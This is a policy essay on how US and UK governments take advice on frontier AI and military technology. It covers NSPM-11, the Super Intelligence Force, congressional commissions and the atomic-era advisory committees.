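| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No task | No task |

Neither document gives anyone the job of advising the president on a particular model. The Federal Register text of the order requires the officials who write the cyber test to consult the chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director", so Wiles will probably hear about a worrying model early. But nobody has to take the test result to Trump with a recommendation, or tell him if the testers disagreed. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex, which may say more.

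The National Security Council used to bring departments together on new technologies. Horizon reports that its cyber staff was not central to drafting the order, and the order gives the council no role. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly did much of the drafting. It has a few dozen staff, and several of those who work on AI have recently left. Under NSPM-11, the science adviser and the cyber director review the testing methods, but the national security adviser does not. In June, Marco Rubio was both national security adviser and secretary of state. Henry Kissinger also held both jobs in the 1970s, but the arrangement makes one of the competing departments responsible for coordinating the others.

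Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs was not among them. The Chairman can still advise Trump directly. Trump may also have expected the Secretary of War, who was an addressee, to consult the Chairman.

One instruction in NSPM-11 shows what such a process can miss. The armed forces and intelligence agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system their people depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind during a war. It could also remove a way to stop a model that misbehaves, since the developer may notice the fault first and know best how to shut the model down. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, so the government should have its own means of stopping them. Still, CAISI's model testers would have been worth consulting on this question, and the memorandum gives no role to the Commerce Department,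 where they work.

The administration's main reason for its approach is speed. In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier presidents for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI, and he wanted soldiers and intelligence officers to have the latest models "without delay". He also stressed an unbroken chain of command, in which elected leaders answer for what the military does with AI. Both are good reasons to avoid a council whose members can block one another, but neither explains why so few people should be involved.

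### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said in September 2026 that he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force, which is a branch of the military. The Super Intelligence Force that he announced on social media on 4 October is a committee of officials. Trump named four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law;
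- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring.

Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Trump as saying they report to "the President of the United States (ME!), and the Chief of Staff". This gives them direct access that AISI's directors do not formally have.

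All four hold civilian posts and have law degrees, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also has a first degree in engineering, but he spent most of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator and has never worked in the technology industry. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They should understand companies and regulation well. None is a research scientist, so they will depend on whoever briefs them.

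Reports differ on who else belongs. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vance and Bessent. A later account of the group's charter, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, lists Clayton as chair and the other three leaders as vice chairs. It also lists Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants. Both accounts may be right, because neither is presented as a full list. Neither includes a serving officer. Hegseth and Michael can speak for the Pentagon, but General Rudd, whose agency designates the covered models, has no reported seat.

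The group's legal basis is also unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traced it to Trump's September order on terminology, but the order's full text, published in Hindustan Times, does not mention the group. Trump's announcement set no deadline and gave no indication of the group's powers. El Cronista pointed out that nothing published gives the group a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed with Trump that September.

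The White House has released few details of the charter, so this account relies on press reports. The Force will examine AI's risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services, as well as biological threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. It has 120 days to send Trump a report on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon committee's report to Congress.

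This is a sensible list, particularly the question about reporting incidents, since the government cannot respond to a breach it has not heard about. But a small group is an odd choice for a 120-day study that consults consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, because that work does not need the speed or secrecy that justify keeping people out. A broader body with its own technical staff would probably do it better.

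### The Justice Department's task force

The clearest public result of the Force so far is the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memorandum signed on 13 October, nine days after Trump's announcement. The department made it public on 5 November. Its members act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and Blanche said they would "facilitate our partnership" with him, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

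Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, and Stephen Weiss, one of Blanche's senior aides, chair the task force. Eight parts of the department send representatives, including the FBI and the divisions for national security and competition. The task force absorbed the staff and open matters of an AI task force that the previous attorney general announced in January. If the task force asks them to, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this step in an emergency, ExecutiveGov reported.

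A link of this kind can give a small group some of the reach it lacks. If prosecutors in several cities saw the same criminal use of a model, the task force could spot the pattern and tell Clayton. But developers may volunteer less about embarrassing incidents because the Force works closely with prosecutors. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem, which is another reason for the Force to consider the idea seriously.

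No recommendation from the Force itself has become public. It may have advised Trump privately about particular models or incidents, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### Dissent, personalities and records

A leader usually chooses close advisers because he is comfortable with them, so he tends to hear his own opinions repeated. Attlee removed the two ministers who had objected to the cost and got the decision he wanted. Some leaders do invite disagreement. John F. Kennedy's executive committee in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 included people who disagreed sharply, but that was Kennedy's choice, and nothing would have stopped him from inviting only people who agreed with him.

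Trump wants the Super Intelligence Force to pursue American primacy in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted on this, and he agreed that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that if a rival were first, the United States would face more dangers and be less able to deal with them. The argument has some merit, since a country that trails in AI may have little influence over how others use it. But Trump has also called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). An official who thinks the race itself is the main danger will find it hard to say so in a group charged with pursuing American primacy.

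Clayton's two jobs make this worse. As Director of National Intelligence, he is responsible under NSPM-11 for collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, while his role in the Force is to recommend policy. Intelligence agencies normally try to keep these tasks apart, so that an analyst who finds China further behind than expected can report it without worrying about undercutting the boss's policy. There is no sign that Clayton has slanted any intelligence. But he now has a public position on the race with China, and his analysts supply much of the evidence for or against it.

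Small groups also change when their members do. The White House AI portfolio went from a venture capitalist to an intelligence chief within two years, and much of Wiles's influence depends on her standing with one president. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Any president can undo an arrangement based only on an announcement, and the next president may not learn how it worked.

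The missing Hyde Park agreement shows the risk of keeping few records. American law now requires White House staff to preserve their papers, but it does not require anyone to write down what was said on a phone call. The public cannot request the preserved papers until five years after a president leaves office.

Another law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, requires many groups that advise the president to publish a charter and open their meetings and papers to the public. It exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders who take part without a vote or a veto do not count as members. If Sacks and Rice are only external participants, the Force can probably hear from both in private.

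Trump could reduce the risk of one-sided advice without making the group much bigger. He could have Clayton attach a page to every recommendation, written by the official who most strongly disagrees with it, and invite whoever tested the model to the meeting. That would take perhaps an hour, which is usually available even in an emergency. Published accounts of the charter mention no such rule.

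## The case for commissions and legislative committees outside the executive

The officials who run the Super Intelligence Force owe their posts to Trump. An adviser in that position can mislead a president without lying, by leaving out a doubt or putting off raising it. Supporters of outside advice want someone else, usually a legislature, to appoint some of the people who examine frontier AI, so that those people can report bad news without losing their jobs.

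Legislatures also make their own decisions. Only Congress could turn the voluntary review of models like Astra into a legal duty and fund the staff to run it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual defence bill. The act for 2026 alone has 37 sections on AI, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The armed services committees lead the work on that bill, and they get much of their information about military AI from the Pentagon, whose programmes they are judging. Members of Congress can look for other opinions, as they did when Richard Garwin gave them his view of the supersonic airliner, but they shouldn't have to depend on someone like him coming forward.

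### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the Truman administration backed a War Department bill that would have left atomic energy largely under military control. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee, held long hearings and wrote a rival bill. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 followed his version. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it.

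The joint committee's powers, some of which Congress added later, were unusually strong:

- The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters.
- All bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy, in either house, went to the joint committee, which could send its own version to the floor.
- It could hire whatever experts it wanted and set their pay. It had about 20 staff, when the law limited nearly every other committee to four professionals and six clerks.
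- From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to bring it certain decisions, such as sharing secret data with another country, and wait 30 days in case it objected.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which tells the committee's history, uses Senator Stuart Symington's case to illustrate the value of the first power. Although he had spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee, the military refused to tell his foreign relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. He learned how many there were, and where, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

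The committee did little in its first three years. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, McMahon pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman agreed to the programme in January 1950. One political scientist credited the committee with that decision, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with almost all the progress on civilian reactors. This probably gives the committee too much credit for the hydrogen bomb decision, since the Joint Chiefs wanted the bomb too.

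The committee usually got its way by taking part in the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions before they were final. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953 to 1958, tried to withhold some information because he was also Eisenhower's personal adviser, and the committee fought him for years. Its senators then insisted on assurances from his successor, John McCone, about how he would run the agency, and McCone later supported the committee's programmes even against Eisenhower's budget policy. Congress therefore gained an informed voice in atomic policy, but it also made one of the president's officials partly answerable to the committee.

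### Why Congress abolished it

Secrecy made the committee powerful inside Congress as well. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, found that few other members knew or cared much about atomic energy. The House and Senate received one finished bill instead of a choice between two, and they nearly always followed the committee when it was united. The committee settled many important questions with the executive in private. According to Power Magazine, a trade journal, the Atomic Energy Commission also learned to use the committee as protection against the White House.

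The members also shared the goal of getting more nuclear power sooner, which made them energetic but poor judges of its dangers. Symington was shocked at how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, had with the committee. In 1974 Congress passed Symington's bill requiring the committee's members to report to both houses every year, in open session as far as possible, according to The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802 Nuclear Energy Reports* (1974).

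By 1974 many people were worried about reactor safety and argued that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two that year. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other committees had wanted its jurisdiction for years, and in 1977 Congress abolished it.

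The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested reviving this kind of joint committee for intelligence, but Congress did not take it up. "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee," a Senate aide said in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). A version for AI would be weaker than the original, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of veto that the original committee held over executive decisions. The new committee could examine a plan to share an AI model with an ally, but could stop it only by getting a new law passed.

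Congressional committees still have a right to information, but it no longer has the same effect. The rules of both congressional intelligence committees contain the words "fully and currently informed", yet the 11 September commission called oversight of intelligence dysfunctional. A committee also needs enough staff to know what to ask for. On AI, it would need a right to information from the companies as well. The government owned most atomic secrets in 1946, but OpenAI and Anthropic own most of the information about their models, so a duty to inform that covered only federal agencies would leave much of it out.

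Party politics might be less of an obstacle than usual. The atomic committee never had to work while different parties controlled the House and the Senate, and a new committee would not have to for two years, because Democrats are about to take both. However, the Republican president would have little reason to help it.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

A temporary commission is easier to create, because no existing committee has to give up jurisdiction. In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise the president and Congress. Legislators appointed twelve of its fifteen members, and the defence and commerce secretaries the other three.

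Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chairman. The other commissioners listed in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) include Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research office; Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator; and Steve Chien, a NASA scientist. The list includes no serving military officers. Four commissioners held senior posts at companies that sell cloud computing, as VentureBeat reported in *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

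The commission began work in March 2019 and had received more than 200 briefings by November, some of them classified. Its executive director, Bajraktari, writes in *Letter from the Executive Director* that government departments lent it soldiers and civil servants. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

Schmidt explained the commission's approach in *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the transcript of an event co-hosted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. A friend with a doctorate on the subject had told him that most commissions fail because everyone admires their reports but nobody acts on them. So his staff drafted legislation that Congress could put straight into the defence bill. From March 2020 the commission also sent its recommendations in batches, which let Congress act on some before the final report.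 Some staff later took government jobs, and Schmidt called such people "emissaries".

### How much of its advice became law

There does not seem to be an independent count of how many of the commission's recommendations Congress enacted. The commission said that 19 were in the defence bill that Congress approved in December 2020, according to an extract from Wired republished by CompTIA, a trade association. Schmidt estimated in 2023 that "something like two-thirds" of the legislation his staff had drafted was now law. Neither figure gives the share of all recommendations enacted, and the total number of recommendations is also unclear. The final report made 45, according to With Honor's *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, but a single earlier batch contained 35, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations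 To White House, Congress*.

Still, Schmidt's commission, which no crisis had prompted, probably did better than most. The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions. Governments fully adopted around 31% of the recommendations when no crisis had prompted the commission, and adopted about half when one had, according to a memo from FDD (2025).

A recommendation can also become law in a weaker form, as happened to the commission's plan for a steering committee with an intelligence chair. Even then, the executive may not carry out what Congress enacts. Representative Mike Gallagher co-chaired a similar body on cyber security, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. He complained in 2023 that the law required a national cyber exercise and a plan to keep the economy running, and that neither had happened in a meaningful way. The Solarium Commission's successor project,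 CSC 2.0 (2025), found that the share of its 82 recommendations in full effect had fallen from 48% to 35% in a year. A commission that has closed can do little about this. Schmidt founded a private think tank to continue his commission's work, but it has no official standing.

### Commissioners with something to sell

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, disputed the independence of Schmidt's commission because so many of its members ran or had run large technology companies. The commission proposed that the Pentagon build an AI platform on services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies". In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies that had executives on the commission.

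Readers of the report had no easy way to separate Jassy's judgement of the country's needs from his knowledge of Amazon's products. The contract doesn't prove that the commissioners were serving their employers' interests, because the Pentagon had its own reasons for using several suppliers and the companies it chose were the obvious American ones.

Congress is partly to blame, because it told the commission to find ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. With those instructions, the commission was unlikely to spend much time on whether to slow down, whoever its members were. A better mandate would cover both how to advance AI and whether to slow down, and a stricter law could bar people with a large financial stake in AI from voting while still letting them give evidence.

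The public could at least examine the commission's work. NSCAI reported that it had streamed five public meetings and released more than 2,500 pages under freedom of information law. It did so partly because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued it, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 and 2020 that it had to release records and open its meetings.

### Committees at Westminster

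British select committees have much less power than the atomic committee did. They question witnesses and publish reports. The government normally replies within two months, but it does not have to agree with them.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, examines the work of the National Security Council. It would be well placed to ask how Burnham's AI committee will fit with that council. But in 2025 ministers turned down its request to question Jonathan Powell, the national security adviser, saying he was a political appointee.

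In January 2025, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), a report by the eleven MPs on the House of Commons Defence Committee, found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric on AI and reality. It said the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. A sub-committee had gathered the evidence with help from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. It heard from academics, a retired air marshal, five companies including Palantir and Anduril, a minister, a senior official and a serving general. As far as the public record shows, this is a wider range of people than Washington consulted over Mythos. But a general election interrupted the work after the last hearing in March 2024, so the evidence was ten months old when the report appeared.

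In 2023 a House of Lords committee studied AI in weapons. Its members included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff. Peers like these know how the ministry works and no longer need anything from it, which left Houghton free to criticise his own committee's remit. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he argued that AI attacks short of war, such as interference with elections or power supplies, were a far greater risk than the weapons it was studying. The former national security adviser Lord Sedwill, who was giving evidence, broadly agreed. Sedwill had begun by declaring that he sat on the board of the arms maker BAE Systems, which had also sent the committee evidence. He still had that interest, but declaring it let others take it into account.

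The committee asked the government to define autonomous weapons, publish what it spends on military AI and stop using secrecy to avoid accountability. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) rejected the definition because campaigners might use it as a starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. The government gave no spending figure and compared calculating one to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. It promised to share "suitable information" with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", which leaves ministers to decide what is suitable. It accepted that people who operate these weapons need proper training. It also put its reasons on the record, which is more useful to Parliament because the next committee can test them.

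### A second AI commission

At the 2023 event, Gallagher joked that he would serve on another cyber commission if Schmidt would lead a second one on AI. A month later Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a National AI Commission. Each party would have chosen ten of the commission's twenty members, drawn from computer science, industry, labour, civil society and government. They would have had six months to write an interim report and another six to finish. The bill did not pass, but it remains a reasonable template for a commission on frontier AI if its drafters add security clearances and a right to company data.

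Congress has since used the model for its National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose duties mirror those of Schmidt's commission, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Senator Todd Young chairs it, and four members of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission were also serving legislators. Legislators who sit on a commission can introduce its recommendations as bills, which outside experts cannot do.

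A commission independent of the president will not necessarily advise caution. Congressional leaders appoint the members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a permanent body that urged Congress in November 2024 to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Speed is a stronger objection to outside advice than secrecy, since the atomic committee handled some of the country's most sensitive information for 30 years. Schmidt's commission closed 13 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the biotechnology commission took about three years to report. A new commission could not have advised on Astra's release, though it could have proposed rules for the next one. Even on Lieu's timetable, a commission that started work in early 2027 would finish in 2028, so it would have to send Congress its first draft laws within months to influence the next defence bill.

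## Whether soldiers and civilians give different advice on new weapons

The mix of soldiers and civilians advising a president matters much less if both would give him the same advice on a new weapon. The atomic bomb is the best test of whether they would. American officers, scientists and politicians all advised on it between 1945 and 1950, when few people understood the technology, and most of their papers are now public.

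### The Interim Committee

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the war secretary, set up the Interim Committee, with Truman's approval, to advise on atomic policy. All its members were civilians. Stimson chaired it, and the others were James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became secretary of state; Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy; William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state; George Harrison, an insurance executive who worked for Stimson; and three scientists, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and General Marshall came to several meetings but were not members.

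Groves later claimed that Stimson had created the Interim Committee "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the world that civilians had shared in the decision. Arthur Compton thought it "a foregone conclusion" that the United States would use the bomb. Both remarks appear in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014).

On 31 May 1945 the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested demonstrating the atomic bomb to the Japanese first. The others present feared that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners to the site, according to a history by the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. On 1 June the government's Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

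Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, they thought the United States had even more reason to keep the bomb hidden, since the arms race would start in earnest the morning after its first appearance. They also wrote that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". An army censor changed the end of that sentence to "considerations, merely, of military tactics".

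The scientist James Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to catch up with the United States. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the scientists' forecast was much closer.

Stimson referred the objections to a panel of four physicists. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had no special competence in political, social or military problems. Morton (1990) recounts in *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who signed for the panel, admitted years later that they "didn't know beans about the military situation". Yet their answer depended on whether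 Japan would surrender without an invasion or an atomic attack, which was a military question.

The committee that advised on the bomb did not include Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, whose knowledge of Japan could have helped it. Grew had been ambassador in Tokyo for ten years and was urging Truman to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. The Joint Chiefs did not advise on the bomb as a body either. Morton found no evidence that Truman asked the military staffs for their views or that they offered any. Truman did meet the Chiefs on 18 June to discuss the invasion of Japan. Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy later recalled raising the bomb there, but the minutes mention only "certain other matters", according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005).

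Most of the scientists had little influence. In a poll of more than 150 at the Chicago laboratory, about two-thirds wanted a demonstration first, on a military target or in an uninhabited place. In July Leo Szilard, one of the seven who had signed the report, collected about 68 signatures on a petition to Truman, who never saw it. Bard, who had agreed with the rest of the committee on 1 June, changed his mind and asked unsuccessfully for Japan to be warned.

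### What the generals thought

Marshall, the head of the army, also had doubts. On 29 May he told Stimson and McCloy that the first target should be purely military, such as a naval base. If they had to choose a city, he wanted a manufacturing area, with enough warning for people to leave. Two days later Stimson proposed to the Interim Committee that they give no warning and choose a target surrounded by workers' houses, and Marshall, who was there, did not object.

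The historian Bernstein (2015), who has studied McCloy's minutes, thinks Marshall might have changed the target if he had gone to Truman, who wrote in his diary in July that only soldiers and sailors would be hit. But Marshall was loyal to Stimson and did not bypass him. In the same conversation on 29 May, Marshall had also suggested using gas against Japanese troops, which Stimson and McCloy did not want to do. He was more cautious than his civilian colleagues about the atomic bomb but less cautious about gas, an older weapon.

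The other chiefs' positions are less clear. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, condemned the atomic bombings as barbarous in his memoirs, and the wartime heads of the navy and the air forces also questioned them after the war. But Bernstein found no sign in the records, including Leahy's own diary, that Leahy had raised the moral objection beforehand. Leahy, whose expertise was in conventional explosives, had told Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

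Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, the old imperial capital. Stimson refused, and took the matter to Truman when the city came up again. In an interview from about 1963, published in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Groves was still complaining of Stimson's "interference". After the attack on Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would be ready within days. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use the bomb without the president's express authority.

 

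In 1945 a general and a group of physicists both wanted to spare civilians, while another general, war secretary Henry Stimson and four other physicists did not insist on it. Stimson worried about killing civilians and spared Kyoto, but he still proposed an attack without warning. The scientists' advice probably depended more on where they worked than on their profession. Those in Chicago had finished most of their share of the work and had time to think about the consequences, while those at Oppenheimer's laboratory in Los Alamos were still rushing to complete the bomb.

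### Separate committees for scientists and soldiers

After the Second World War, scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against the army's bill on atomic energy, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Congress passed Senator McMahon's alternative instead. Time reported in the summer of 1946 that the House had wanted one of the five members of the new Atomic Energy Commission to be a military officer, but gave way when the Senate insisted on five civilians.

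Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president appointed a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters. The armed forces had a Military Liaison Committee. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it grew out of an amendment that General Leslie Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to offer.

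The soldiers had a stronger right to object than the scientists did. If the Military Liaison Committee objected to something the commission did, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could take the objection to the president. The scientists advised only the commission, which did not have to follow their advice.

For three years this difference hardly mattered, because both committees wanted more and better bombs. Oppenheimer, who chaired the scientists' committee, recalled that they had concluded early on, "with some melancholy", that the commission's main job was to supply weapons. Someone studying the two committees in 1948 could reasonably have concluded that soldiers and scientists gave the same advice.

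### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended this agreement. Edward Teller, Lawrence and a few other physicists wanted to quickly build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The commission asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

Eight of the nine met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that it would use up reactor capacity that could make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. They also saw few targets big enough to need such a weapon. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they believed America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

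Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, went further and argued that the United States should never build it, because a weapon of unlimited power might become a weapon of genocide. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb evil in any light, but wanted the United States to renounce it only if the Soviet Union promised to do the same. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad, and had written beforehand that he disliked the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

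The Joint Chiefs disagreed. They told the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. They thought the bomb might deter a war, and they doubted that Moscow would match any American restraint. They wanted to find out quickly whether it would work and decide later how many to make. They were less sure of its military uses. When Omar Bradley, their chairman, met the scientists in October, he described its main value as psychological.

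The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb, so in November Truman gave the question to Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission. Johnson and Lilienthal got on so badly that the three met together only twice. In January Johnson sent the Chiefs' latest paper straight to Truman, who told an aide that it made a lot of sense. The scientists could not reach Truman directly and had to rely on Lilienthal to speak for them.

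At a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, the three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb, although Lilienthal explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. The advisers said yes, and he approved the work.

Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb before 1949, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The six scientists' hope of setting an example was therefore probably misplaced. But they were right to doubt the design they were considering, which did not work. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

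Herbert York, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have delayed work on the hydrogen bomb with little military risk. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb of comparable design until November 1955. York thought that even if the United States had started in earnest only after a smaller Soviet test in 1953, it would have been at most slightly behind, and it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. His argument is persuasive on the military danger, though Truman could not have known this in 1950.

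The hydrogen bomb decision is the clearest case of soldiers and scientific advisers disagreeing over whether to develop a weapon. But the Chiefs had not asked for the bomb before Teller and his allies began to promote it, and two of the three men who took the question to Truman, both civilians, agreed with the Chiefs. If Truman had consulted Teller instead of Oppenheimer, he would have heard a scientist argue for the bomb more enthusiastically than Bradley did.

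### Kennedy and the Chiefs in 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy gathered about a dozen advisers, later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. General Maxwell Taylor, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was the only officer among the regular members.

The Chiefs wanted a surprise air attack on the missiles and other military targets, and prepared for an invasion. On 19 October they met Kennedy, who was leaning towards a naval blockade. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him that this was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Chiefs argued that a blockade would give the Soviet Union time to finish and hide the missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and others preferred a blockade because it let Kennedy apply pressure without killing anyone and left him free to attack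 later.

Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The Chiefs suspected that Khrushchev was playing for time and still recommended preparing an attack. Taylor passed on their paper without endorsing it.

Civilians had not been united either. Kennedy at first expected to bomb the missiles, and Acheson, by then an outside adviser, argued for an air strike throughout. One of the best reasons for caution came from General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike. He told Kennedy on 21 October that it was not certain to destroy even all the missiles the Americans had found.

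Russian evidence released since then makes an invasion look much more dangerous. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate at the time, and nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons. Neither the Chiefs nor McNamara knew this. Kennedy's choice was safer because it left room for mistakes about what was in Cuba.

### Studies of soldiers and the use of force

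LeMay was so memorable that he may have given people the wrong idea of what generals usually advise. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts compared the advice of American officers and civilians on the main decisions about using force from 1945 to the early 1970s. He found that the military chiefs were not generally keener than the civilians to intervene. Once a war had begun, the chiefs tended to want to use more force and to use it faster. They had most influence when they advised against fighting, since presidents found it hard to start a war that their generals opposed.

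Betts could read what particular people recommended at particular meetings, which is much better evidence than a general's reputation. But his cases were few and came from one country, and officers may have softened their advice when they knew what the president wanted. He also had to judge which of two recommendations was more aggressive, which is not always obvious.

*Choosing Your Battles* (2004), by Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi, draws on a survey of about 4,900 Americans in 1998 and 1999, including officers, prominent civilians and members of the public. Respondents said how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 6,000 among senior officers, 19,000 among prominent civilians and 30,000 among the public. The officers and prominent civilians gave almost the same average for defending Taiwan, about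 17,500. A few very high answers can raise these averages, and survey respondents are not responsible for the consequences of their answers.

Feaver and Gelpi also counted the military veterans in the cabinet and the House of Representatives from 1816 to 1992, and compared the totals with American disputes involving threats or uses of force. When veterans held more of the seats, the United States started fewer disputes but used more force in the ones it started. This fits what Betts found. However, the share of veterans rises after big wars and then falls slowly, so it is hard to separate their influence from other changes in those years. Most of the veterans had also served briefly and long ago, so they are a poor proxy for serving generals.

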